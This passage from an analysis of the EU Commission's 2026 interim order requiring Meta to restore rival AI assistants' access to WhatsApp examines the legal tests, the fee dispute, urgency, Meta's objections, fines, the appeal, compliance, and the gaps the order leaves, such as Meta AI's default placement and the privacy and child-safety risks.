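The WhatsApp decision applies this reasoning to an API that Meta built for other businesses and had opened to AI assistants. It states that "access does not need to be indispensable". Steptoe, writing before the full text was published, had expected indispensability to be one of the decisive questions in the main case. If the courts decide that *Bronner* applies after all, the Commission's case will be much harder to prove.

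Schrepel analysed 676 Commission decisions and found that the WhatsApp order was the only one to cite the Android Auto ruling. In earlier cases where a company cut off an existing customer, the Commission weighed the past supply as one factor within the stricter test. In the WhatsApp case, past supply helps determine which test applies. This gives messaging companies an awkward incentive to never let outsiders build on their services, since those that never have keep the protection of the stricter test.

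The Commission replies that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access", so it cannot argue that access discourages investment. This is a good answer for WhatsApp but a weaker one for a company still deciding whether to open its platform. Such a company may prefer to keep its platform closed or admit others only for a fixed period.

### Was the fee really a ban?

In its decision, the Commission calls the fee "equivalent to a refusal to provide access". Its competition chief, Ribera (2026), said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, which in practice blocked every assistant except Meta's.

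OpenAI's behaviour supports her view. It did not bring ChatGPT back to WhatsApp while Meta was charging for access. ChatGPT returned on 13 July, but only in the European Economic Area, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Brazil's competition authority had also made Meta suspend the ban, but Meta still charges assistants there. OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving Brazil out, and one company's choice does not prove that nobody could afford the fee.

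A price of zero is harder to justify. Schrepel finds no precedent for it in the Commission's earlier orders on abuse of dominance, and the decision does not settle what fee would be lawful. The best defence is that Meta had chosen that price itself, and that a temporary order preserving the previous arrangement avoids a long argument about costs. But Meta would have a stronger complaint if the final decision required it to carry rivals' messages for free indefinitely.

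### Urgency

To show urgency, the Commission argued that Meta had closed WhatsApp to rivals while small firms and newcomers could still challenge the leading assistants. An assistant that loses this route to users also loses the data and feedback they provide, and may be unable to catch up by the time an investigation ends. Ribera warned that the market "could have tipped", meaning one company could have gained a lead that nobody else could overcome.

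This prediction is more plausible for some companies than for others. ChatGPT would have survived without WhatsApp, but Luzia started there and had a much smaller audience elsewhere. The Commission was protecting competition in the whole market, so it did not have to show that the ban threatened the biggest rival.

The June order came too late to undo some of the harm. Before the ban took effect, OpenAI told users to link their WhatsApp number to a ChatGPT account if they wanted to keep their conversations, because WhatsApp did not support exporting them. People who missed that message in January had already lost their history.

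### Meta's objections

When Meta announced the ban, it said that chatbots had "placed a lot of burden on its system" and needed a kind of support it was not ready to provide, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*. A service that answers millions of open-ended questions probably does send more messages than a travel company. But Meta could have limited the volume instead of banning every rival, and it later offered to carry the same messages for a fee. Ribera said the order only required Meta to return to what it had been doing, which needed no new engineering.

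Meta also argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp because they can reach people through their own apps and websites, and OpenAI is launching ChatGPT on the messaging services Kakao and Viber. The Commission rejected both this argument and the technical one, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Other routes exist, but a small developer has to spend heavily on advertising to get people to try a new app, and it can avoid much of that expense by offering its assistant on WhatsApp.

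Meta's most effective public argument was that the Commission had let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026)). Ribera answered that the rules apply regardless of a company's nationality. She said that half of the companies that complained were American, and that Europe's roughly 6,700 AI start-ups could use the access too.

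In June, Meta's complaint was somewhat misleading. Businesses paid for other kinds of message, such as advertising, but they could reply to customers' questions for free, just as the order required for AI assistants. On 1 October Meta began charging all other businesses for those replies again. The travel company now pays when its chatbot answers a customer on WhatsApp, while OpenAI pays nothing when ChatGPT answers the same person. Although Meta created this difference, free access now looks more like a subsidy than it did in June.

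### Fines, appeal and compliance

The order lasts until the European Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta had five working days to comply. If Meta breaches the order, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover, or impose daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so the daily payments could reach about $27.5 million, more than 200 times the maximum daily penalty for one violation in the xAI turbine case.

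Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The appeal does not automatically suspend the order, but the court could suspend it, as it did in the IMS Health case. The Commission has a better argument than it had in that case, because this order restores access that rivals already had. Meta might still object to the order's three-year length. AI assistants change quickly, and by 2029 a temporary order could have shaped the market as much as a final one.

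Meta appears to be complying with the order. Its pricing page, updated on 15 October, lists no charge for AI assistants in the European Economic Area since 13 May. ChatGPT's return to WhatsApp in July is further evidence. OpenAI had not brought it back during Meta's free month, but few companies would relaunch a service that might have to close again a few weeks later. The order gave OpenAI a reason to expect access to last.

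There is less evidence that the order has made the market more competitive. The Decoder gives no user figures for the relaunched service and does not report that Copilot or Perplexity, which Meta had also removed, has returned. Even if ChatGPT recovered all its WhatsApp users, that would show only that the order had helped the best-known assistant. It would be stronger evidence of competition if Luzia and newer assistants gained users they could not have reached through their own apps.

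### What the order leaves alone

Meta AI is still built into WhatsApp, whereas users have to find and add a rival's number. Many people will use the assistant that is already there. The order does not address this advantage, which Italy's original investigation was meant to examine.

The order also does not apply outside the EU. Meta allows rival general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it, so people with British, Kenyan or American numbers still cannot use them on WhatsApp. Country codes show where numbers come from, so Meta can easily open the service to rivals in one country and keep it closed in another. Meta began allowing rival assistants in Turkey on 15 October, at no charge.

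Other platforms need their own rules. In July, the Commission used the Digital Markets Act to set terms for rival assistants on Google's Android, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. But Steptoe found that none of the Act's duties properly fitted WhatsApp.

The order does not make assistants safer. The Commission did not test whether the readmitted assistants give dangerous advice, and it did not make safety a condition of access. Meta's ban did not protect users either, because it removed every rival, however safe, and kept Meta AI. If Meta wanted to exclude one assistant because it was dangerous, the exception in the Android Auto ruling might not apply, since it concerns the platform's security and not the quality of the advice. Meta would presumably have to rely on its older terms of use, and the Commission would have good reason to check whether the danger was an excuse.

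Other laws, including the GDPR, still apply to each assistant, but reaching assistants through WhatsApp can create new risks. WhatsApp's encryption stops outsiders from reading messages in transit, but an assistant's developer has to process a question to answer it, and people used to private conversations on WhatsApp may forget that this contact is a company. OpenAI limits *1-800-ChatGPT* to people aged 13 and over, but users can start without an account, so a ten-year-old with a phone may need only the number.
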